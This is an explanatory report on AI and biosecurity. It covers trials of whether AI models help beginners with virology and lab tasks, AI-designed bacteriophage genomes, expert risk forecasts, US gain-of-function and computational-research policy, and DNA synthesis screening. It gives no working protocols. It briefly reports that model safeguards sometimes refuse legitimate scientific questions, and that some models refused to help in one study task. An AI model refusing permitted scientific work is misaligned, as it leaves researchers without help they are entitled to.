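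A knowledgeable model is of little use to someone who cannot get the knowledge out of it. To find out whether beginners can, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared people who had several AI models with people who had only the internet. ("In silico" means done by computation, without laboratory work.)

Ten participants with no background in science or technology worked through written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and working without them. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically completed one longer task, either with the models or without. The most involved tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were among the best available in mid-2025.

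Across eight sets of tasks, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two groups. The share of right answers was about 3.4 times as high with the models, which is still a large effect.

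Beginners using AI models scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.2% for experts. They also outscored experts on the questions about dangerous pathogens. Experts did better on ordinary molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the beginners' 25.3%.

The models often did better alone than beginners did using them. On the molecular biology questions, the models scored 49%, nearly twice the beginners' score. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but recognizing a good answer takes some knowledge, and some participants presumably rejected correct ones.

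In one long virology task, participants with AI models scored 53% and those without them scored 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that the task depended on, and they suspect that this removed the hardest part, which was finding it. If so, some of the help a model gives is in finding the right paper. The result is weak evidence for this, however, because the participants' instructions accidentally omitted a required part and some models refused to help.

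The headline result also needs some caution. Ten people answered most of the written questions, which is a small sample however many questions each answered. Participants also knew when they had AI help, which may have affected how hard they tried. The gap between 5% and 17% is probably too large for either problem to explain away, but it measures only how well people answered questions.

### Beginners in a laboratory

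*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 beginners on laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods involved. A statistician from outside the team randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, which ran the trial, calls it the largest and longest in-person randomized trial on AI and biology in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

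The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks modeled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

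Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed all three central tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical, and two more would have put that group ahead.

The trial found no significant benefit, but it could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few participants succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

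The AI group appeared to do better on the smaller steps. In that group, 53 people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 42 in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in the number who succeeded fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

To use more of this information, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical analysis. They treated the tasks as related examples of laboratory work, so that each task's result informed the estimates for the others, and they allowed for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there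 is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range.

For example, if 20 of 100 beginners would succeed at a task with only the internet, the best estimate is that about 28 would succeed with AI, but the number could plausibly be as low as 15 or as high as 52. Fewer than 20 would mean that AI made beginners less likely to succeed. The estimated probability that AI helped at all is 85.5%.

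This is decent evidence of a modest benefit, and stronger evidence against a very large one. It is weaker than the evidence a planned test would provide, because the researchers turned to this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned ones. It also concerns single tasks, as the trial did not require anyone to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project.

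The participants' conversations with the models help explain the results. The models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Assembling DNA was harder because the models had to analyze sequences and recommend particular supplies, and they were often wrong. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group lost some confidence in the models, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

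The outcome surprised most specialists. Experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) surveyed before the results were known had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat as a result.

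### Why the results differ

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two February studies the most rigorous attempts so far to replace theory with measurement. The studies used models of about the same age but reached very different results.

| Task | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on dangerous pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
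| Designing DNA on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology problem, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Growing cells in a laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The first four rows give average scores from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two give the share of people who succeeded in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, so they have already identified the problem, described it in the right terms and left out irrelevant details. A beginner whose cell cultures are dying may not know which details matter, and so may ask the model the wrong question. The beginner may also spend a week acting on a bad answer that an expert could discard.

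Laboratory work involves long sequences of steps. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each step right will complete ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time. A model that improves a few of the steps may barely change the final result if the person keeps failing at another one, but a model that fixes the step where most people fail could raise completion rates sharply. This is a good reason to measure progress at each step as well as at the end.

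Some skills, such as keeping a culture free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are hard to convey in text and easier to learn by watching, which probably explains YouTube's popularity. The models have a related weakness. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tested them on revising laboratory procedures, they did relatively well at drawing conclusions from evidence, but worse when the answer depended on an expert's sense of what was most likely or would work best.

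However, the trial does not show that tacit knowledge is a solid barrier. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a much better result than the researchers had expected for a task that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Assembling DNA was harder, and it depends partly on analysis that a computer can do. Models have improved at such analysis since mid-2025, so the next trial may well find a larger effect.

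The trial may also have understated what the models of 2025 could do. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, even though a picture of a failing experiment can be very informative. But participants who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped.

The METR article proposes running trials like this about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still meaningful. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology test questions. Trials with expert teams would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. The lack of expert trials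 is a serious gap, since trained people may have the most to gain from a model that can already outscore them on tests.

### Can AI design a new virus?

A separate question is whether specialized biological tools can create something that no expert could have created before. In 2018 the National Academies ranked entirely new pathogens low among their concerns. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, their 2025 study, reached a similar conclusion about AI. The committee judged that biological tools could already help design relatively simple things, such as individual proteins and toxins. It found no tool that could design a new virus from scratch, and too little suitable data to train one. It also stressed that any design would still need laboratory work.

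In September 2025, six months after that study came out, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a California research organization, posted a result that complicates the second judgment. *Science* published it in August 2026. The team used AI models trained on genomes to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

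AI can now design a working virus, but good evidence still supports the claim that it cannot design a new human pathogen from scratch. The team started from a small, very well-studied bacteriophage, and the models' training data excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants (a precaution that now appears in proposed rules for biological tools). Viruses that cause human disease generally have more complicated relationships with their hosts, and nobody can test thousands of candidate designs on people.

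Still, the result weakens the reasoning behind the older judgments. The 2018 committee assumed that people would have to understand a pathogen before they could design one, but the models produced working genomes by learning patterns from existing ones, without anyone having to explain why each design should work. How far this method extends probably depends on the available training data, as the 2025 committee thought.

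The judgment about laboratory work holds up best. Only about one design in 20 worked, and finding out which ones took skilled people with a well-equipped laboratory. The committee's view of simple molecules also stands, though the tools have become faster and easier to use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described progress in protein and genome models in spring 2026 as incremental (NTI, 2026). It also noted that AI coding tools were lowering the barriers to computational biology, which have so far helped limit who can use biological tools.

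### What forecasters expect

Tests and trials measure what people can do, but governments also want to know how likely a disaster is. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% when specialists assumed that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Over ten years, those annual risks would amount to about 3% and 14%. Most respondents expected that models would not reach that level before 2030, but SecureBio's testing suggested that o3 had reached it by April 2025.

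These estimates don't establish that the risk is now 1.5% a year, because the respondents were estimating the probability of something extremely rare, with almost no past events to check their estimates against. They also tied their estimates to a written test, and the laboratory trial has since given reason to doubt that a model with a high score on it gives beginners much practical help. The people who forecast the results of that trial expected AI to more than double the success rate, and it did not. Forecasters may also have overestimated how much AI raises the risk of epidemics.

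The Forecasting Research Institute's later paper, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, links the trial more directly to the wider risk. Respondents considered a future trial in which AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, and they associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several, which is consistent with the emphasis on intent at the Livermore workshop. When they learned the actual results of the trial and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together. This suggests that some of the earlier disagreement was about facts an experiment could settle, though it does not show that the respondents were right.

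### Why controls on materials may not be enough

Even if AI gives attackers substantial help, a government could respond by strengthening the controls it already has, because even someone with a perfect plan needs equipment, supplies and somewhere to work. SecureBio acknowledges that biology differs in this way from computer security, where a model can do damage directly. Screening DNA orders can stop a dangerous purchase whether the buyer's plan came from a textbook or a chatbot.

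Existing controls have large gaps, notably for privately funded research, DNA orders and designs that resemble nothing on a list of agents. These gaps existed before AI, but most people could not exploit them because they lacked the skill to make a pathogen. As that skill becomes easier to acquire, the gaps become more dangerous.

That is a reason to close the gaps, but it does not by itself show that governments should control AI models. Models with safeguards sometimes refuse to answer legitimate scientific questions, and the safeguards have been unreliable. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90% of the AI-assisted participants gave no indication that safeguards had caused them any difficulty, though the models they used date from 2025.

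The better argument for acting on models is that neither set of controls is complete, so each can catch some of what the other misses. The specialists in the 2025 forecasting survey took this view. They estimated that mandatory screening of DNA orders, combined with stronger safeguards on AI models that companies kept under their own control, would bring the annual risk back down from 1.5% to 0.4%. This is again an opinion about a rare event. SecureBio goes further and wants developers to withhold advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

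Deciding how much to restrict models on current evidence is harder. The laboratory trial does not justify treating every chatbot as a weapon, but it tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. Developers have had to decide when to add safeguards without a definitive study. The METR article supports preparing early, because good safeguards take months to build and developers need time to reduce mistaken refusals. A few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a model that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can tighten the safeguards if the next trial finds a larger effect. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this after release, so it needs much stronger evidence of safety beforehand.

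## Oversight of dangerous experiments and of computational research

A scientist cannot take back a dangerous result after publishing it, just as a developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Governments have dealt with the problem in science for much longer, mostly by trying to identify risky experiments before they begin. The United States has rewritten its rules for identifying them several times since 2012. The latest version, dated July 2026, bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments but leaves researchers largely free to design the same organisms on a computer.

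### How a state chooses what to review

Officials look for dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results could be directly misused to cause serious harm. Almost any result in biology could indirectly help somebody do harm, so reviewing everything would overwhelm reviewers with harmless projects. The word "directly" excludes most of biology, but researchers filling in grant applications need a more concrete definition.

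A rule can require review of an experiment based on the organism, the change made to it, or the harm the result could do. Suppose a team wants to make a harmless soil bacterium resistant to an antibiotic. A rule based on organisms would cover the project only if the bacterium was on its list. A rule based on changes would cover it if creating drug resistance in any microbe was enough to require review. A rule based on harm would probably exempt it, since the bacterium makes nobody ill. Most real rules combine these approaches. They must also specify who makes the first judgment, which is nearly always the researcher, and whether reviewers can stop the work or only comment on it.

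### American rules from 2012 to 2025

The first American DURC policy followed a dispute about bird flu research. In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin produced versions of the H5N1 virus that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The government's biosecurity advisory board at first wanted the journals to leave out important details, but in 2012 it accepted publication of revised papers. Anthony Fauci, who led the federal institute for infectious diseases, argued that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and that science had to stay ahead of it. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments began.

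The March 2012 policy required federal agencies to search their grants for projects that combined one of 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven listed kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy shifted much of this work to universities and other institutions, which had to identify such projects and set up committees to review them. The rules were fairly easy to apply because they covered only listed agents, but the list included no coronaviruses, even though one had caused the SARS epidemic of 2003.

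In October 2014, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, following guidance that the White House had issued that January. The guidance described the pathogens of concern rather than listing them. They were ones that a researcher had enhanced and that were likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease. Few projects fitted this description, and the health department reviewed only a handful.

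In May 2024, the Biden administration combined the two approaches in one policy. One part paired a longer list of agents with nine experimental outcomes, and another covered enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential, whether or not they were on a list. The policy also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computational research that could produce models for designing these pathogens.

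That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime and included a separate provision on DNA synthesis. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued a notice carrying out the suspension on June 18, 2025. According to the University of Maine's *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025), the notice's definition covered research that makes an agent more pathogenic or more transmissible. The replacement policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline.

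### What the 2026 policy covers

The U.S. government describes the 2026 policy as a shift from lists to risk. Research with a biological agent is dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms (hypothetical life built from mirror images of natural molecules)
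- weakening a useful immune response to the agent, or a vaccine against it
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or a similarly critical system. Its examples include the loss of trade in an important farm product and a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. The harm can include an "information hazard", which usually means knowledge that is dangerous in itself. The policy sets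 no minimum death toll or financial loss.

A wider category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can still receive federal money after a review. It covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to the same serious consequences. Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates forbidden research from research that needs a review. If experts put the chance of a dangerous outcome at 5%, they would probably agree that the project needs a review, but they could reasonably disagree about whether the government may fund it.

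### From attestation to penalties

A university virologist who wants a federal grant must first judge whether her project falls into either category and attest to her answer in writing. A designated university official also certifies the application. If the project may fall into one of the categories, the virologist conducts an initial risk-benefit analysis with the university's institutional review entity, a group of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.

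The Fink committee proposed giving this job to existing biosafety committees. The 2026 policy makes the entity a separate body, though it encourages universities to include biosafety committee members. Biosafety committees may soon have more work, since NIH (2026) has proposed extending its biosafety rules from engineered genetic material to all biohazards.

If an agency is considering the project for funding, the virologist and the entity write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must change the experiments so that they do not become dangerous gain-of-function research. Making such research safer is not enough. The plan then goes to a single review body for the whole federal government, which should respond within 90 days, or 30 for expedited cases. The body makes a recommendation, and the agency decides. Although the body is called independent and its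 members must have no conflicts of interest, it is not entirely independent, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it.

After the award, the university's entity checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

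A university that violates the policy may be sued for fraud, in addition to losing federal funds for up to five years. Grant agreements must state that compliance with the policy is material to the government's decision to pay. Materiality is one of the things the government must prove under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding it. That law triples damages and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf, so universities have a strong financial reason to check what their researchers attest.

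### Which deadlines the government has met

Agencies had until October 18, 2026, counting from July 20, to establish the review body. By mid-November, none appeared to have announced it. This suggests a delay, since the policy requires the body to provide its members' names, but agencies could have set it up without publicity.

Guidance to institutions and the government's list of foreign entities of concern were both due by November 17. In its *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list with entries up to November 16, the day before the deadline, Harvard Medical School was still telling researchers to watch for the guidance. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to form their review entities, appoint the responsible official and set up annual training.

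According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects flagged under the 2025 notices remain paused until the guidance and the review body are in place, so any delay prolongs the pause. Some projects may have been waiting since mid-2025. The policy also gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance for their own missions, so the wait could last into January even if agencies meet that later deadline.

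### Designing a virus and building one

The policy's rules for AI come mostly from one passage on in silico research. The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent designed by computer. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even to design new biological agents, "unless it involves an entity of concern".

| Case | Can the federal government fund it? | Other duties under the policy |
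|---|---|---|
| A model that only designs genomes | Yes | The university still evaluates the project |
| Building one of the designs | Not if it is dangerous gain-of-function research; potential cases need independent review | Attestation, risk plan and yearly checks |
| Building the design with private money | Not relevant | Yearly reporting by institutions with federal life-science funds; encouragement for others |
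| The same computation with an entity of concern | No | Disclosure of foreign partners and changes in key personnel |

A laboratory could use a federal grant to train a model that designs complete viral genomes, including those of viruses that infect people. The policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, so the researcher would presumably still have to evaluate the project and attest to the result. But she could truthfully say that it was not dangerous gain-of-function research, because the definition requires a biological agent and a computer file is not one. This is in tension with the policy's concern about information hazards, since the genome of a working human pathogen could be such a hazard.

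Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the administration chose to monitor AI instead of banning funds for research that uses it. The White House science office will convene an interagency group to follow developments involving both AI and biology. The policy does not give this group the power to stop a project.

Exempting computation has a reasonable basis. A design cannot leak from a laboratory, most designs fail, and the same methods help researchers develop antibodies and vaccines. But computation is starting to replace some of the experiments that the policy regulates. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, scientists used to need animal experiments to learn how mutations affect the hosts a virus can infect, and models can increasingly predict this. The paper argues for reviewing risks and benefits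 before developers build such models. Under the American policy, a researcher who gets the answer from a model avoids the review. Using a model also avoids the risk of a laboratory accident, but the answer may be just as useful to someone planning an attack.

Once a design is built, the policy's ordinary tests apply again. The viruses that the Stanford and Arc Institute team designed with AI infect only bacteria and were more than 90% similar to known viruses, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* They still fit the policy's definition of a biological agent, which includes microbes that harm any living organism. Changing which bacteria they infect would count as one of the seven outcomes. Such a project would fall outside the ban only because it is very unlikely to cause serious harm to society. A project to build a human virus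 with a new host range might fall under the ban, in which case the government could not fund it.

The policy applies the same tests to an AI-assisted design as to any other, and it withholds federal money only from designs that meet both parts of the definition. Wain-Hobson, in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, reads the policy too broadly, as prohibiting researchers from turning AI-assisted designs into real pathogens.

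Those tests are difficult to apply to an organism that nobody has made. Wain-Hobson attributes some of the Stanford team's success to luck. At the team's success rate, a single design has about a 6% chance of working, but a batch as large as theirs will almost certainly contain at least one that does. The policy covers the proposal as a whole, so reviewers should presumably judge the batch. Doing so could make a large difference for AI-assisted projects, because a model can produce hundreds of candidates at little extra cost.

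If a private foundation pays for the same construction at a university that receives federal life-science funds, the funding ban does not apply. The university must still identify potential and prohibited gain-of-function work and report it to its main federal funder every year. A company without federal funds does not have to report such work, although under the policy, failing to adopt similar oversight could affect its eligibility for federal money later. CITI Program, a provider of research compliance training, notes that the 2025 order separately calls for a strategy on research without federal funding. For now, such a company could build a dangerous virus from an AI design without violating this policy, though it might violate the select agent rules if the virus was close enough to a listed one.

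Even computational research can become ineligible for funding if it involves a foreign partner. The policy forbids federal funding for any life-science research, whatever its subject, that takes place in a country of concern or that an institution or individual of concern conducts outside the United States. The government could therefore fund an American team to design dangerous viruses computationally, but could not fund a joint model with such an institution, even if the model designed only harmless viruses.

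This restriction limits who takes part and who gains the knowledge, but it is easy to get around. If the American team publishes its model with open weights, the foreign institution can download it. Under the policy, research institutions should avoid releasing information that compromises national security, which may cover some models. But the policy does not specifically address model weights, so universities would have to decide for themselves which models are too dangerous to publish.

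### Lists against consequences

In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of biology societies, Cobb (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The law firm Butler Snow warns institutions in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research* that the new requirements could apply to research on any biological agent.

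A list has the advantage that two people who check it will nearly always get the same answer. A university can compare it with the contents of its freezers, and a researcher who ignored it cannot easily claim an honest difference of opinion. But a new AI-designed virus would not be on the list, and the rule would not apply until regulators had found out about the virus, assessed it and added it. *Achieving bottom-up ethical, legal, and societal implications and responsible research and innovation*, a paper on synthetic biology in Japan, raises the same concern about organisms that scientists may engineer to be unlike anything in nature.

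A rule based on consequences can apply to a new agent immediately, but it requires researchers to predict what an unfamiliar organism will do, and some will get it wrong. Suppose agencies receive 10,000 proposals, 20 of which are dangerous. If researchers recognize 18 of the 20 and mistakenly flag 2% of the harmless ones, reviewers will receive about 218 proposals, of which about 200 are false alarms. The other two dangerous proposals will go through with a statement that they raise no concerns.

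The 2026 policy allows the federal review body to randomly audit up to a quarter of these negative statements each year. In the example, the body would check almost 2,500 proposals at most, with a one-in-four chance of finding each of the two dangerous ones. Clearer definitions would probably help more than a larger audit, because they would reduce both false alarms and missed cases.

A state can use both approaches. The 2024 policy used a list for some projects and a description for others, and the select agent list still applies alongside the 2026 policy. But the research rules no longer include a list that researchers can check to see when they definitely need a second opinion. The agencies could restore some of that certainty by including worked examples in their guidance, without limiting the policy to the agents in those examples.

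### Objections to the ban

Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports several objections to the policy. The American Society for Microbiology said that it "broadly defines several categories of research" and that shutting them down would make it harder for the country to deal with infectious disease. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend more on safe facilities and training than prohibit research. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

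Doran's question has a fairly clear answer, because the 2012 and 2014 rules did not apply to unlisted agents and the 2017 guidance led to very few reviews. The complaint about breadth is more convincing. The government says the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, and a footnote says their potential benefits should count when weighing the consequences of research. But the main text says dangerous gain-of-function research should not take place "in any circumstance". A scientist who needs a drug-resistant strain to test a new treatment may not know which statement applies to her.

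NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy with three principles in a Wall Street Journal article that Nextgov quotes. He argued that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders should be accountable for reporting them. Most critics could accept the second and third principles. The main dispute is whether the banned experiments can provide important knowledge that safer ones cannot.

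Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, thinks they cannot. Responding to a defense of gain-of-function research by Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, he distinguishes dangerous gain-of-function research from the rest and asks for a single example in which the dangerous kind helped develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. He fully supports research on dangerous viruses that already exist in nature.

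Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College London, makes the opposite case in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*. She argues that tracing the steps by which an animal virus might adapt to people can help authorities stop it. She cites her colleagues' research on the H5N1 strain that reached American dairy cows. They showed how the virus had become better at growing in mammalian cells, but also found that its adaptation to cows made it less likely to spread through the air between people. This is useful, but it concerns changes that had already happened in nature, so it does not quite meet Wain-Hobson's challenge. Defenders also point out that health agencies watch circulating flu strains for mutations that such experiments identified. That is a real benefit, though it is hard to know how much earlier a warning would come because of it.

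In a 2026 *Nature* article, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that DURC policies should reflect the risks of AI and other recent technologies while recognizing the wider benefits of genetically modifying viruses. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* reproduces the proposal. The American policy partly meets this proposal. It covers organisms that scientists build from AI designs and creates a group to monitor the field, but it does not require special review of a model that could produce those designs.

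### Rules that apply whoever pays

Barclay describes a British system in which researchers must submit a risk assessment for every project to local and national regulators. The assessment must state what they will do when they engineer a virus, what they will not do, and how they will respond to something unexpected. British rules on genetically modified organisms apply to companies as well as universities, however they are funded, and EU rules on modified microorganisms work in a similar way. Both therefore have wider coverage than the American funding rules, but their main purpose is to prevent accidents rather than misuse.

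China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, divides biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk according to the harm it could do to public health, agriculture and the environment. High-risk and medium-risk work requires official approval or registration. Only organizations legally established in China may do this work, and they must assess its risks and prepare plans to control them and respond to emergencies.

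The Chinese tiers depend on potential harm, as the American categories do, but the law also requires ministries to publish standards and a catalog showing which activities belong in each tier. A good catalog could provide much of the clarity of a list. Activities in China's highest tier must go through an approval process, whereas research in the highest American category is barred from federal funding. The Chinese law also covers private companies, so a company using its own money to build a dangerous AI-designed virus would need official approval in China but not under the American research policy.

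The Chinese law does not set separate rules for AI models. It defines biotechnology broadly, as studying, altering, synthesizing and using organisms, so officials might apply it to computational design. They might or might not treat a genome-design model as high risk before anyone had built one of its designs, depending on how they interpreted the law's risk tiers.

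## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A dangerous organism designed on a computer can't cause harm until somebody makes it, which usually starts with an order to a company that sells synthetic DNA. Since 2010 governments have tried to get these companies to check what they are making and for whom, but for most of that time the checks were voluntary. In November 2026 the United States made them a condition of federal life-science funding. The requirement doesn't cover buyers who receive no such funding.

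### Where a file becomes a molecule

A DNA sequence can be written as text using four letters, so anyone can copy it, email it or have a model generate it. A synthesis company builds the matching molecule and mails it to the customer. According to JCVI, the genomics institute founded by Craig Venter, security officials worry that a terrorist might build a virus from its known sequence without obtaining a sample. The Federal Select Agent Program's locks, inventories and background checks would not prevent this, because they protect samples.

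In 2002, researchers made poliovirus through chemical synthesis, which showed that the worry about misuse of synthetic DNA was realistic (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2006, a Guardian reporter bought parts of the smallpox genome by mail order. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes the purchase and adds that ordering components is only one step in a difficult task.

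Regulators like to screen DNA orders because there are relatively few suppliers, and each must have the sequence before making it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, far fewer than the number of biology laboratories or copies of a popular open-weight model. Suppliers therefore have the relevant information before anything dangerous exists. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls them one of the few chokepoints between digital know-how and biological capability. This is true only while people need a supplier to make DNA, and benchtop synthesizers may change that.

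### Checking the customer and the sequence

Most screening follows a pattern that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set in 2010. As *Safety by design* describes it, the supplier checks the customer and the sequence, and looks more closely if either check raises a concern.

The customer check establishes whether the buyer is who they claim to be and whether their institution does this kind of work. Software does most of the sequence check by comparing the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, someone at the company looks into the project before filling, delaying or refusing the order, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order a piece of a dangerous virus. Neither check is much use alone, because a sequence that is routine for a university with the right containment can be alarming when the buyer has no laboratory.

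Following up on matches takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a company receives 50,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and a specialist spends two hours on each flag. The reviews would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year for one person. If the company made the software more sensitive and it flagged 5% of orders, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, and many more scientists would have to wait for their DNA.

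Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that relying on voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Screening costs money and delays orders, and a company occasionally must turn down a sale that a less careful rival may then win. The largest suppliers have nevertheless screened voluntarily for years, many through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

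### American rules before 2026

Companies started screening before the government asked them to. According to Epstein and colleagues, private developers wrote screening software in the mid-2000s. The federal biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, called for official guidance in 2006. HHS received 22 public responses to a draft in 60 days, then issued its voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* in 2010. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, this was the first national guidance on the subject in the world. The industry consortium published its own, more detailed protocol the same year.

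The 2010 guidance covered only double-stranded DNA, and only sequences of at least 200 base pairs that were unique to agents already under federal control. HHS replaced it in October 2023 with guidance that was still voluntary but broader in scope. According to the department's summary, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the new guidance added RNA, single-stranded DNA and benchtop machines, and reduced the minimum length for screening to 50 nucleotides (the letters of the sequence). It also broadened the definition of a sequence of concern to cover stretches of DNA or RNA that contribute to the harmfulness of a pathogen or toxin, whether or not the organism they come from is on a control list.

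The White House science office (OSTP) first tied federal funding to screening in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had requested. Under the framework, researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy only from suppliers that met its standards. *Providers* (2025), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists six duties for those suppliers: screen orders, screen the customers behind worrying orders, report suspicious orders, keep records, protect their data, and state publicly, or to the customer and funder, that they were doing all this. No one was assigned to verify that statement before the DNA shipped.

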